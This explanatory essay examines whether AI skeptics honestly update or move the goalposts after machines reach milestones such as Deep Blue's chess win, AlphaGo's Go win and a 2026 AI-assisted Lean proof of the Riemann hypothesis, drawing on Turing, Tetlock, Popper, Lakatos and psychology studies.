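# How AI Skeptics Revise Their Claims When Machines Do What They Said Machines Could Not

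## What people mean when they say a machine cannot do something

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people use intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For more than seventy years, some people have publicly argued that machines cannot do some of these things, and machines have since done many of them. People still dispute whether the doubters then changed their minds honestly or merely changed the test. A fair answer in each case depends on the exact words of the original claim, which are often less clear than people on either side remember.

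A *skeptic* is anyone who argues in public that AI, or some kind of AI, does not or will not do a given thing. A philosopher who thinks that no machine could feel grief and an engineer who doubts that this year's robots can fold a shirt are both skeptics, though they may agree on nothing else. A *cannot-claim* is a public statement that machines, or machines of a certain kind, do not, will not or could not do a given task. The *milestone* for a cannot-claim is the event that would show it to be false. For "no program will beat the world chess champion", the milestone is a program doing so, and few milestones are as clear.

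### The milestones and the machines behind them

Three milestones have firm dates:

- In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built, beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, a result that many people took as a verdict on computers and games, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before.
- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google program for the ancient board game Go, won four of five games in Seoul against the champion Lee Se-dol, as Park (2026), in *If AI can find the answers, what’s left for us*, recalled a decade later.
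- On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language with a *proof checker*, a program that verifies every step. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of the following day, the people who look after Lean and its library of mathematics certified it as correct.

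Translation and creative writing have no such dates, because nobody holds a world title in either and no program can check a poem the way Lean checks a proof. Chess, Go and proofs written in Lean are *formal domains*, which have completely specified rules and possible moves, so deciding the result takes no human judgement. Much AI progress falls between these cases and is measured on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. People choose which score on a benchmark counts as a milestone.

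The machines differ as much as the tasks. Deep Blue won mainly by *brute-force search*, which means examining very many possibilities quickly instead of judging which few matter. Such a program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some depth. A formula scores the position at the end of every line. Working backwards, the program assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, and it plays the move with the best score it can guarantee. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. The difficulty is that the number of lines grows rapidly with depth. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player roughly 250, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means about 1.5 million lines in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

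AlphaGo therefore needed a way to pick out the promising moves. Its designers used neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. According to a 2016 *New York Times* article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the networks learned first from millions of moves by human players and then from games that AlphaGo played against itself. To look ahead, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations at random.

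A *large language model*, the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text. Instead of writing rules for it, developers train it on vast amounts of writing, slightly adjusting the network's numbers to raise the probability it gives to the actual next word. To produce text, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Developers now usually add further training that rewards correct answers. A language model can attempt a much wider range of tasks than a search program such as Deep Blue, which could only produce chess moves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?", which a language model will attempt in dozens of languages.

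### Turing's catalogue

The best-known early list of things machines supposedly cannot do is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then went through the objections he expected, including a group he headed "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who argue this way grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but say that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing "something really new".

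Turing observed that people usually offered no support for their claims that a machine could not do something. He guessed that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen in their lives, which were ugly, built for one narrow job, and useless for a slightly different one. They concluded, mostly without noticing, that machines in general must be like that. Turing called this scientific induction and thought the sample far too small for it. He compared it to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

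Turing thought many of the limits people saw in machines came from lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare, and the computer at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits. His forecast for the end of the century assumed about a billion, some 6,000 times as many, but still only 125 megabytes. If he was right, "a machine cannot have much diversity of behaviour" was a fair description of the machines of the 1940s, but people had mistaken it for a limit on all machines.

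Some claims about what machines cannot do are ambiguous and need clarifying before anyone could test them. One is the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing separated errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine outputs something false. An idealised machine cannot commit an error of functioning, because by definition it has no faults. But a machine can commit an error of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

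He also did not expect a working method to settle the matter. He wrote that if someone describes how a machine could do X, the audience tends to find the method "really rather base". People now use the term *AI effect* for a similar reaction, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine does it.

### Five kinds of claim

Turing's diagnosis rests on a distinction that people blur in ordinary speech, between what existing machines do and what any machine could ever do. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes with approval, read this as a statement about the machines built or planned at the time, which did not seem able to originate anything, though people have long quoted it as a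 law about all computers. On Hartree's reading Lovelace was right, and a later machine that did originate something would not make her wrong.

When people say a machine cannot do something, they may mean that no program now does it. Anyone can check this claim at once, and it soon goes out of date. They may instead mean that no machine will do it before a certain time, or that one particular method cannot do it, which leaves open whether other methods can.

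Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made all three kinds of claim in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he reported that almost none of the AI systems that act in the world can currently predict the outcome of their actions. He also made a loose forecast that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. Finally, he made a claim about a method when he dismissed the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. Browning and LeCun had made a similar claim in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), arguing that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding.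 LeCun has a stake in the matter because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to develop a rival approach, and the companies that sell language models have a stake too.

Forecasts vary in how much they commit the forecaster to. Turing's forecast of what machines *would* do is a useful standard. He wrote that in about fifty years a computer with a store of about a billion digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. The forecast includes a date, a storage capacity, a test and a threshold, so anyone could check whether it came true.

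Other claims are about all machines. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon whose 1949 lecture Turing quotes, declared that "no mechanism could feel" pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. Jefferson offered no proof, but some claims about all machines have been proved. Building on results in logic by Kurt Gödel and others, Turing had shown in the 1930s that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of machines that it will answer wrongly or never answer. People have used this theorem to argue that minds are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of the same kind of limit.

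The last kind of claim is that a machine would need general intelligence to do the task. Douglas Hofstadter gave a well-known example in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which Davis quotes. He guessed that there would be no chess programs that could beat everyone, because a program that good would have general intelligence and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. A claim like this makes chess a *proxy*, a task people use as evidence of a wider ability.

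### What one milestone refutes

AlphaGo's victory shows how unevenly a single event can fall on these claims. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's win, a *New York Times* reporter asked Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, about the prospects for Go. The 2016 article gives Hut's answers and the reporter's own view from 1997. With two more claims that someone might have made at the time, they sort like this:

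| Claim about Go, as of 1997 | Kind | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within months (Hut) | Present state | Still true of 1997 |
| A computer may need a hundred years or longer to beat humans (Hut) | Dated forecast | Wrong by about eighty years |
| Brute-force search alone will not beat a champion | One method | Untouched, since AlphaGo relied on learning as well |
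| No machine will ever beat a champion | Any machine | False |
| A program that beats a champion will show that AI is becoming as good as the real thing (the reporter) | Conditional | Undecided by the match itself |

Hut said "may", and a determined defender could argue that a "may" is never wrong. Hut did not try it.

The conditional claim "If a machine does P, then it has ability G" is false only if some machine does P and lacks G, so a machine doing P does not by itself refute it. Once a machine has done P, the claimant can consistently grant that the machine has G, or give up the conditional and say that P was a poor proxy for G. The claimant cannot consistently keep the conditional and deny that the machine has G.

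The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also refutes some claims and not others. It refutes the claim that no AI system would find a proof of a famous open conjecture. It does not refute Jefferson's claim about feeling, Turing's theorem about unanswerable questions, or LeCun's claim about language models, which did not depend on AI failing at mathematics. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun granted, at a briefing in Seoul five weeks before the proof appeared, that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. He said the gap was in household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training but that are still hard for robots.

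Claims about a method can still be hard to test, because it may be unclear what counts as the method. Suppose developers train a model on text, then on rewards for correct answers, and then connect it to a proof checker. If the claimant did not settle beforehand whether such a system still counts as trained on words and sentences alone, almost no result can refute the claim.

### What a claimant can do when the milestone comes

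A *fallback claim* is the claim a skeptic makes once a milestone has overtaken an earlier one. Making one can be perfectly honest. *Updating* means changing one's stated belief, and how sure one is of it, because of new evidence, and saying so. *Moving the goalposts* means changing what would count as success after somebody has achieved it, without admitting that they met the earlier standard. The same fallback claim, word for word, can come from a person doing either. Broadly, a claimant can do seven things:

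- Concede. When the reporter wrote to Hut after Lee's defeat, Hut replied: "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."
- Narrow the claim. Somebody who used to say that machines cannot learn may now say that they cannot learn from a handful of examples. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remarked in 2016 that AlphaGo needed millions of examples and could not carry its skill over even to a similar game with different rules. Mitchell was describing AlphaGo, but the same words would serve a person in retreat.
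- Deny that anyone has reached the milestone. How much room there is for this depends on the field. For the Riemann hypothesis there is almost none. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several separately written checkers. A doubter has far more room with a translated novel.
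- Say that the task never needed the ability. The reporter had written in 1997 that beating a Go champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 the reporter quoted that sentence and added: "That doesn’t seem so true anymore."
- Say that the claim was about something else. Davis did this on Hofstadter's behalf, between Kasparov's win in 1996 and his loss in 1997. He first wrote that events had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction about chess. He then argued that Hofstadter was right "in a deeper sense", because the real subject had been the power to step outside a game and reason about it, which Kasparov had used to find Deep Blue's weaknesses.
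- Say that only the date was wrong. Enthusiasts can say this too, and the economist Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years is the usual example.
- Fall silent. This is the hardest response to study, because it leaves nothing to quote. Hut's concession is on record because the same reporter went back to him nineteen years later and asked.

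## The charge that skeptics move the goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that their critics do not behave as Hut did. They say that when a machine does what a critic said it could not, the critic concedes nothing and claims the task never required intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described the habit in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field first published in 1979, eighteen years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, she wrote, "a chorus of critics" would say, "that's not thinking".

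Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who then directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the magazine *Wired* much the same in 2002. Whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, he said, "it stops being magical" and people dismiss it as "just a computation". Brooks was describing a reaction to learning how a machine works, much as Turing expected people to find any working method "rather base", whereas McCorduck's critics react to what the machine does. People also dismiss the answers of large language models, even though nobody can explain in detail how a model arrives at a particular answer. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford professor Benoît Monin, who says people respond to each advance with "it's just mimicry and pattern matching".

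The best-known version of the complaint comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory until the early 1970s. Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as Tesler's Theorem, and people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his CV, Tesler dated the remark to about 1970 and corrected the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

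The two wordings express different complaints. The usual one is about the label "AI". Once software that reads printed text became reliable, people kept using it but stopped calling it AI. McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed the successes while AI researchers kept the unsolved problems. In lean years for the field, some researchers avoided the name themselves. All of this can happen without any critic changing a standard, and products lose the label less easily now that companies use "AI" as a selling point. Tesler's own wording is the serious accusation, and it is about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

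Tesler and Brooks both had doubts about AI themselves. Tesler left the laboratory after concluding that AI would not be a usable technology for many years. Brooks wondered, in Edge's *Beyond Computation* (2002), whether researchers were missing something always present in living systems, though nothing outside biology or chemistry. A person can believe that machines lack something important and still think that other skeptics unfairly change their standards.

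### Why no result could ever count

Written out in steps, the accusation is this:

1. A critic says that machines cannot think, and names a task, such as master chess, that only a thinking being could do.
2. A machine does the task.
3. The critic says that the task never needed thought.
4. The critic names another task, such as Go, and the argument returns to step 2.

If the critic will always take step 3, nothing a machine does can change the critic's mind. Under Tesler's rule, intelligence is whatever machines have not yet done, so it is true by definition that no machine is ever intelligent.

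The rule would also make Kasparov's chess count as intelligent in 1996 but not in 1998, even if he played the same way in both years, because a computer beat him in 1997. That is odd, since whether he needed intelligence to play chess surely depends on him.

A critic who reasons by this rule will be as unimpressed by a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as by a checkers program, so we learn nothing about either from the critic's reaction. If the charge is true, it is therefore a reason to stop consulting the critic at all.

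But step 3 can be honest, because some tests were poor and people may find that out only when a machine passes. To support the charge, an accuser has to show that critics drop a standard because a machine has met it, regardless of the standard's merits. Psychologists have looked for something close to that.

### What people do after reading about AI

When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, Monin and Erik Santoro, then a doctoral student at Stanford, noticed that people kept turning the conversation to what AI could not yet do. They suspected that social identity theory could explain this. According to the theory, people define themselves as members of a group partly by contrast with other groups, and AI might now be one of those groups.

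Santoro and Monin (2023) asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were at each of 20 human attributes. The raters put humans ahead on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, having a personality and feeling love. In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees.

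Three more experiments brought the total to 5,111 participants across the five studies. In one, the researchers tested whether the effect came simply from thinking of something nonhuman in human terms. In another, they tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, just mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to rate the shared attributes lower, but that half of the prediction failed. Santoro told Simmons that participants thought logic was as central to human nature as before, even if machines are now better at it. The participants did something like step 4 without step 3, putting more weight on other things without demoting what machines had learned to do. Raising ten attributes does lower the relative standing of the other ten, as an accuser can point out, but a person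 who thinks logic matters as much as ever has not withdrawn it as a standard.

The design limits what the result can show about skeptics. Santoro and Monin compared the average ratings of different groups, so they did not observe any individual changing a standard. They also asked what is essential to being human, not what would prove that a machine is intelligent. Someone can think love is essential to being human and still call a chess program intelligent. The attributes whose ratings rose included humour, love and a sense of right and wrong, which were all on Turing's 1950 list of things people said no machine would have, so anyone who stresses them now may be holding to an old standard.

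Cha, Baek and colleagues had found a similar shift before ChatGPT existed. In a preliminary study for *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), they found that a Go champion's defeat by an AI had threatened people's sense of humanity as rational and refined. They then prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. Those participants were more inclined than a control group to call emotional responsiveness uniquely human and to rate humans above machines on it. Monin pointed out that people used to stress language, reason and logic when they compared themselves with animals. When they compare themselves with machines, they stress feelings, which most dog owners would say dogs have too. As Tesler's remark about animals implied, what people call distinctively human depends on what they compare themselves with.

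Three later studies of related questions had mixed results. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about how people judge art, gives the charge the most support. It found that after the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit's art forums and reviewers on the art site Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. Much else changed in the art world over the same period, including who was posting, so the timing alone proves little. But the preprint also reports a preregistered experiment in which some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one, while others saw only human work. The first group gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI when judging the human-made sculpture. Seeing a machine's work did shift the standard for judging an object, although this too is a difference between groups.

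The other two do not fit the charge well. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and to feel, but considered these abilities less uniquely human. People trying to protect human uniqueness would have considered them more uniquely human.

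Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki ran nine studies with 2,320 participants on how people respond to the threat of automation at work. Gamez-Djokic told PsyPost (*Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*) that people stressed creativity but did not give social skills the same priority, so they do not "simply value whatever they think AI can’t do". They continued to prize creativity even after being reminded that generative AI can be creative. If people discarded each ability as machines acquired it, that reminder should have made them value creativity less. However, these participants were thinking about careers, and may have wanted a skill that goes well with AI whether or not AI also has it.

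A proper test of step 3 would track how the same people rate one attribute as machines acquire it. Santoro and Monin's ratings could provide the baseline, since they were collected in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Santoro and Monin have noted that some distinctive attributes are becoming shared. Personality is an obvious candidate, now that many users think their chatbot has one. If people who rated it essential then rate it lower now, and give no reason except that machines seem to have it, that would be the demotion Tesler described.

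### What experts do after a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did follow the same people over time, though his subject was world politics. He asked experts for forecasts and went back to them once the outcome was clear. Most of those who had been wrong had not seriously changed their beliefs. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say afterwards that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded, and that they would have been right if it had. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last or harden, and said it might well have done so without de Klerk and Mandela.

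Other experts said that they had been off on timing, or that an unlikely thing had happened to happen. CXO Advisory, which summarizes Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that he judged such responses against Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent sure of a theory. Before the event, the expert says that a certain outcome has a 20 per cent chance if the theory is right and an 80 per cent chance if a rival theory is right. Then the outcome happens. The expert's confidence should fall to

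0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5,

or 50 per cent. An expert who still says 80 has ignored numbers that the expert chose.

Tetlock found that the experts who defended themselves most strongly tended not to lower their confidence, while those who offered little defence did lower it. Experts used more defences if they had been more confident beforehand, or if they scored high on "need for closure", a dislike of open questions that Tetlock measured with a questionnaire. He acknowledged that any of the defences might be correct in a given case, since a coup really can almost succeed. But the pattern across many people suggested bias, because being confident or disliking open questions does not make bad luck more likely.

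This is good evidence that knowledgeable people protect their claims, and AI skeptics are presumably no exception. But skeptics have fewer excuses than Tetlock's experts once a machine does what they said it could not. The Soviet coup happened once, so people can argue about how close it came to succeeding. Chess programs did not go back to losing after they first beat the champion, so the win is hard to dismiss as luck. Skeptics who said no machine would do it therefore gain little by claiming they were almost right. Their remaining excuses are mostly that the task was a bad test or that the claim was about something else. Enthusiasts whose forecasts fail can keep saying they were only wrong about the timing, because the event they predicted could still happen.

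### Five skeptics who never moved

Someone who accuses skeptics of moving the goalposts can misread the public record, even with excellent evidence about human nature. Suppose five people say in the same year that machines cannot think, and each names the one task that would change their mind. Alma names chess, Bruno names Go, Carla names a medical exam, Dev names the proof of a famous conjecture and Edith names running a household. None of them changes their test. Every ten years a machine does another of the tasks, and the person who named it stops writing about AI.

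| Year | Task a machine has just done | Who goes quiet | What an observer hears next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Chess | Alma | "No machine can play Go" (Bruno) |
| 20 | Go | Bruno | "No machine can pass a medical exam" (Carla) |
| 30 | Medical exam | Carla | "No machine can prove a famous conjecture" (Dev) |
| 40 | Famous proof | Dev | "No machine can run a household" (Edith) |

None of the five skeptics moved a goalpost, but an observer who treats them as one group will record four retreats, from chess to Go to the exam to the proof to the household. Edith has been saying "a household" for forty years. If the other four went quiet because the machine persuaded them, they did what the accusers say skeptics never do, and the observer has counted each change of mind as a moved goalpost.

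The observer hears the claims one after another because of who gets quoted. After the Go match, journalists who want a doubter stop calling Bruno and start calling Carla, whose claim still stands. If the machines had done the tasks in another order, the same five people would have seemed to retreat through a different sequence of claims. Real coverage probably has a similar bias. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, the media prefer decisive and flamboyant experts to equivocal ones. A skeptic who has just conceded a claim no longer sounds very decisive.

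The observer's notes would be the same if one person had named all five tasks in turn, or if Alma had conceded, Bruno had fallen silent and Carla had joined only in year 15. McCorduck's sentence about the chorus of critics is true even if no critic spoke more than once.

The pronoun "we" hides the same problem. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the view of the writer's friend that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and that the goalposts shift whenever AI improves. The friend may well be right about what people would have accepted in 1995, but names no one who set a standard then and has since abandoned it.

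It makes a practical difference whether the objections come from one critic who keeps changing the test or from many critics with different tests, although an AI developer might answer that there is always another objection either way. No result will ever persuade a critic who keeps changing the test. If the critics have different tests, each result should persuade at least one of them, and their number should fall unless new doubters keep joining. To find out which is happening, someone has to count the critics who are persuaded and the new ones who appear.

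### What it takes to convict one person

The charge therefore has to be proved against one person at a time. An accuser has to quote that person setting a standard before the milestone, such as "If a machine beats the champion, I will agree that it thinks." A person who said "Machines can't think; they can't even play chess" was using chess as an example, and can later mention Go instead without breaking a commitment.

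The accuser then has to show that a machine met the standard as the person stated it, and that the same person later added a new demand. If that demand already appears in the person's writing from before the milestone, the person held two standards all along and a machine has met one of them.

Finally, the accuser must look for an admission, because someone who says openly that the old standard was wrong has changed their mind. The lack of an admission is weak evidence of moving the goalposts, since most people who change their minds never publish the fact. Often the only way to find out is to ask them.

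By this standard, Hut, the reporter who interviewed him, and Hofstadter would all be cleared of moving the goalposts. Hut conceded, and the reporter quoted the old standard for Go while withdrawing it. Davis defended Hofstadter's chess prediction, so any objection to that defence applies to Davis rather than Hofstadter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Hubert Dreyfus by name of moving the goalposts on chess, so anyone can at least check the charge against Dreyfus's long published record.

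## The defence that the beaten tests were poor tests

A skeptic accused of dropping a test after a machine passes it may reply that it was a poor test. When a machine without general ability beats the world chess champion, people learn that playing chess well doesn't require general ability. A skeptic who then stops treating chess as a measure of general ability is responding to evidence.

Some AI researchers, like the skeptics, overrated chess. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that the game involves planning, complex perception, memory and several kinds of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, quotes this list and describes the assumption behind it, that a machine would need these abilities to win. He replies that humans use them to play chess, but a program can win by shortcuts that have little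 to do with human thought.

### What a win at chess is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on whether such shortcuts exist. Suppose that before a match a skeptic gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of having general ability. A machine that has it wins with probability 0.9. A machine that lacks it, the skeptic thinks, almost never wins, and does so with probability 0.01. After a win, the probability that the machine has general ability is

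0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09 ÷ 0.099 ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose that search alone is enough to win with probability 0.8. The same win then gives

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.11.

A skeptic who expected only a machine with general ability to win should be almost convinced that the winner has it, while one who knows that search can also win should barely raise an initial estimate of 10 per cent.

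An accuser will object that the skeptic changed 0.01 to 0.8 only after losing, just as Tetlock's experts made excuses once they knew the outcome. That objection is fair if the loss is the skeptic's only evidence. But anyone could find out that Deep Blue won by search and could only choose chess moves, so its win showed that a machine can beat the champion without general ability.

Skeptics have a harder time making this argument about large language models. How these models work is still poorly understood, so the claim that one succeeded by a shortcut is conjecture.

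### What the defence costs

A skeptic who raises an estimate from 0.01 to 0.8 admits to having been badly wrong about what chess requires. When the same skeptic says that another task needs real intelligence, listeners should trust the claim less.

How much less depends on how good they thought the skeptic was. Suppose that good judges of what tasks require are right 95 per cent of the time and poor judges 50 per cent, and that a listener is 80 per cent sure that the skeptic is a good judge. The skeptic's claim then has a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86 per cent chance of being right. If it fails, the chance that the skeptic is a good judge falls to

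0.8 × 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29,

and the next claim has only a 63 per cent chance of being right. After a second failure the figure is 52 per cent, little better than a coin toss.

These figures affect what the listener should expect of the next task. As before, a machine has a 10 per cent chance of having general ability, and if it does, it will do the task with probability 0.9. Without general ability, it succeeds with probability 0.01 if the skeptic's claim is right and 0.8 if the claim is wrong.

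| Trust in the claim that the task needs general ability | Chance that the machine does the task | Chance that it has general ability, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (complete trust) | 10% | 91% |
| 86% (no claim has failed yet) | 20% | 45% |
| 63% (one has failed) | 36% | 25% |
| 52% (two have failed) | 44% | 20% |

Each failure should make people less surprised, and less impressed, when a machine does the next task. A skeptic who is unimpressed by a new milestone is therefore consistent only if they admitted beforehand that it might well happen. The inconsistent skeptic uses the top row before the event to say that machines will not do the task, and the bottom row afterwards to say that doing it means little.

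The calculation is a little unfair to skeptics, because these claims mostly get noticed when they turn out to be wrong. If a task really does need general ability, machines without it keep failing, and newspapers don't report that. A fair tally would include the tasks that skeptics named decades ago and machines still cannot do. It would also count the errors of enthusiasts who, like Newell, expected a chess champion to need general abilities.

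### Good and bad revisions

The philosopher Karl Popper worried about people who could explain anything after the event. In *Science* (1957), the text of a 1953 lecture, Popper recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had not seen the child, but he explained the case at once by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper thought that Adler's theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers would have refuted it if they had found no such shift.

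Popper granted that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an assumption for the purpose or by reinterpreting the theory. But the theory then loses its scientific status, because a theory that its admirers will always save no longer rules anything out. He asked people to state in advance which observations would count against them. He also distinguished Marxists, who in his view had made testable predictions and then reinterpreted them when they failed, from the followers of Freud and Adler, whose theories nobody could test. AI skeptics can make either mistake. Some name chess as a test and later explain away the machine's success, while others never name a test, so nobody can show that they changed it.

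People can also protect a claim from counterevidence by changing a definition. In a section of Popper's *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which Conjectures and Refutations' *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017) reproduces, an imagined opponent points out that this can keep any theory in agreement with the facts. The English philosopher Antony Flew gave the move its popular name, "no true Scotsman". Somebody says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, meets a Scotsman who does, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would. The answer turns a claim that one counterexample could refute into one that is true by definition.

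Flew's speaker keeps his generalization by denying that the counterexample is a true Scotsman. A skeptic who says that Deep Blue was not *really* playing chess does the same. But a skeptic who uses the poor-test defence can accept Deep Blue's win and give up the generalization, by saying "so chess never needed general ability after all".

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought Popper's early rules were too strict. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades although Mercury's orbit did not fit it. They also kept Copernicus's, although it implied an apparent shift in the positions of the nearest stars that nobody detected until 1838. Lakatos thought they were right to keep both theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. Every theory faces some contrary evidence, so we learn little from seeing somebody revise one.

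Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, compared each version of a theory with the one before. He called a change progressive if the new version predicts more than the old one and some of the additional predictions come true. He called it degenerating if people reword the theory to cover the awkward case and it then predicts less than before.

Lakatos gives a mathematical example of how a claim can shrink. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians once conjectured that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every solid with flat faces. For a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, the answer is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender can exclude solids with hollows or tunnels, but this also excludes some solids for which the answer is 2. If the defender keeps excluding counterexamples, the conjecture ends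 up covering only the solids for which it holds. "Machines cannot do what needs real intelligence" shrinks in the same way if its defender stops counting each task as needing real intelligence once a machine does it.

After 1997 somebody could have said that search works for chess because a player has fairly few legal moves and a formula can score the positions well enough. This revision leads to the new prediction that the same method should have much more trouble with Go, where a player has many more moves to choose from. AlphaGo did turn out to need trained neural networks as well as search. A person who said only that chess "turned out not to need intelligence" may have been just as honest, but that claim gave no way to predict which task machines would do next.

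### Why chess looked so hard

*Moravec's paradox* is a more ambitious attempt to say which tasks machines will master next, and it predates Deep Blue's victory. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People find chess harder than seeing because their brains are much worse at it.

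Moravec also tried to quantify the difference. A 1998 paper of his (copy from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) starts from the retina, which makes about ten million detections of edges or movement a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, noted that chess machines became champions with about a thirtieth of that power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply, and the figure happens to be the one the theory needs.

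Moravec's prediction about the order of events is more useful. He pictured a "landscape of human competence" that rising computer power gradually floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines have since proved hard theorems, while robots still struggle with household chores, so he got that order right. Social interaction fits less well, because chatbots could converse fluently before robots could do housework.

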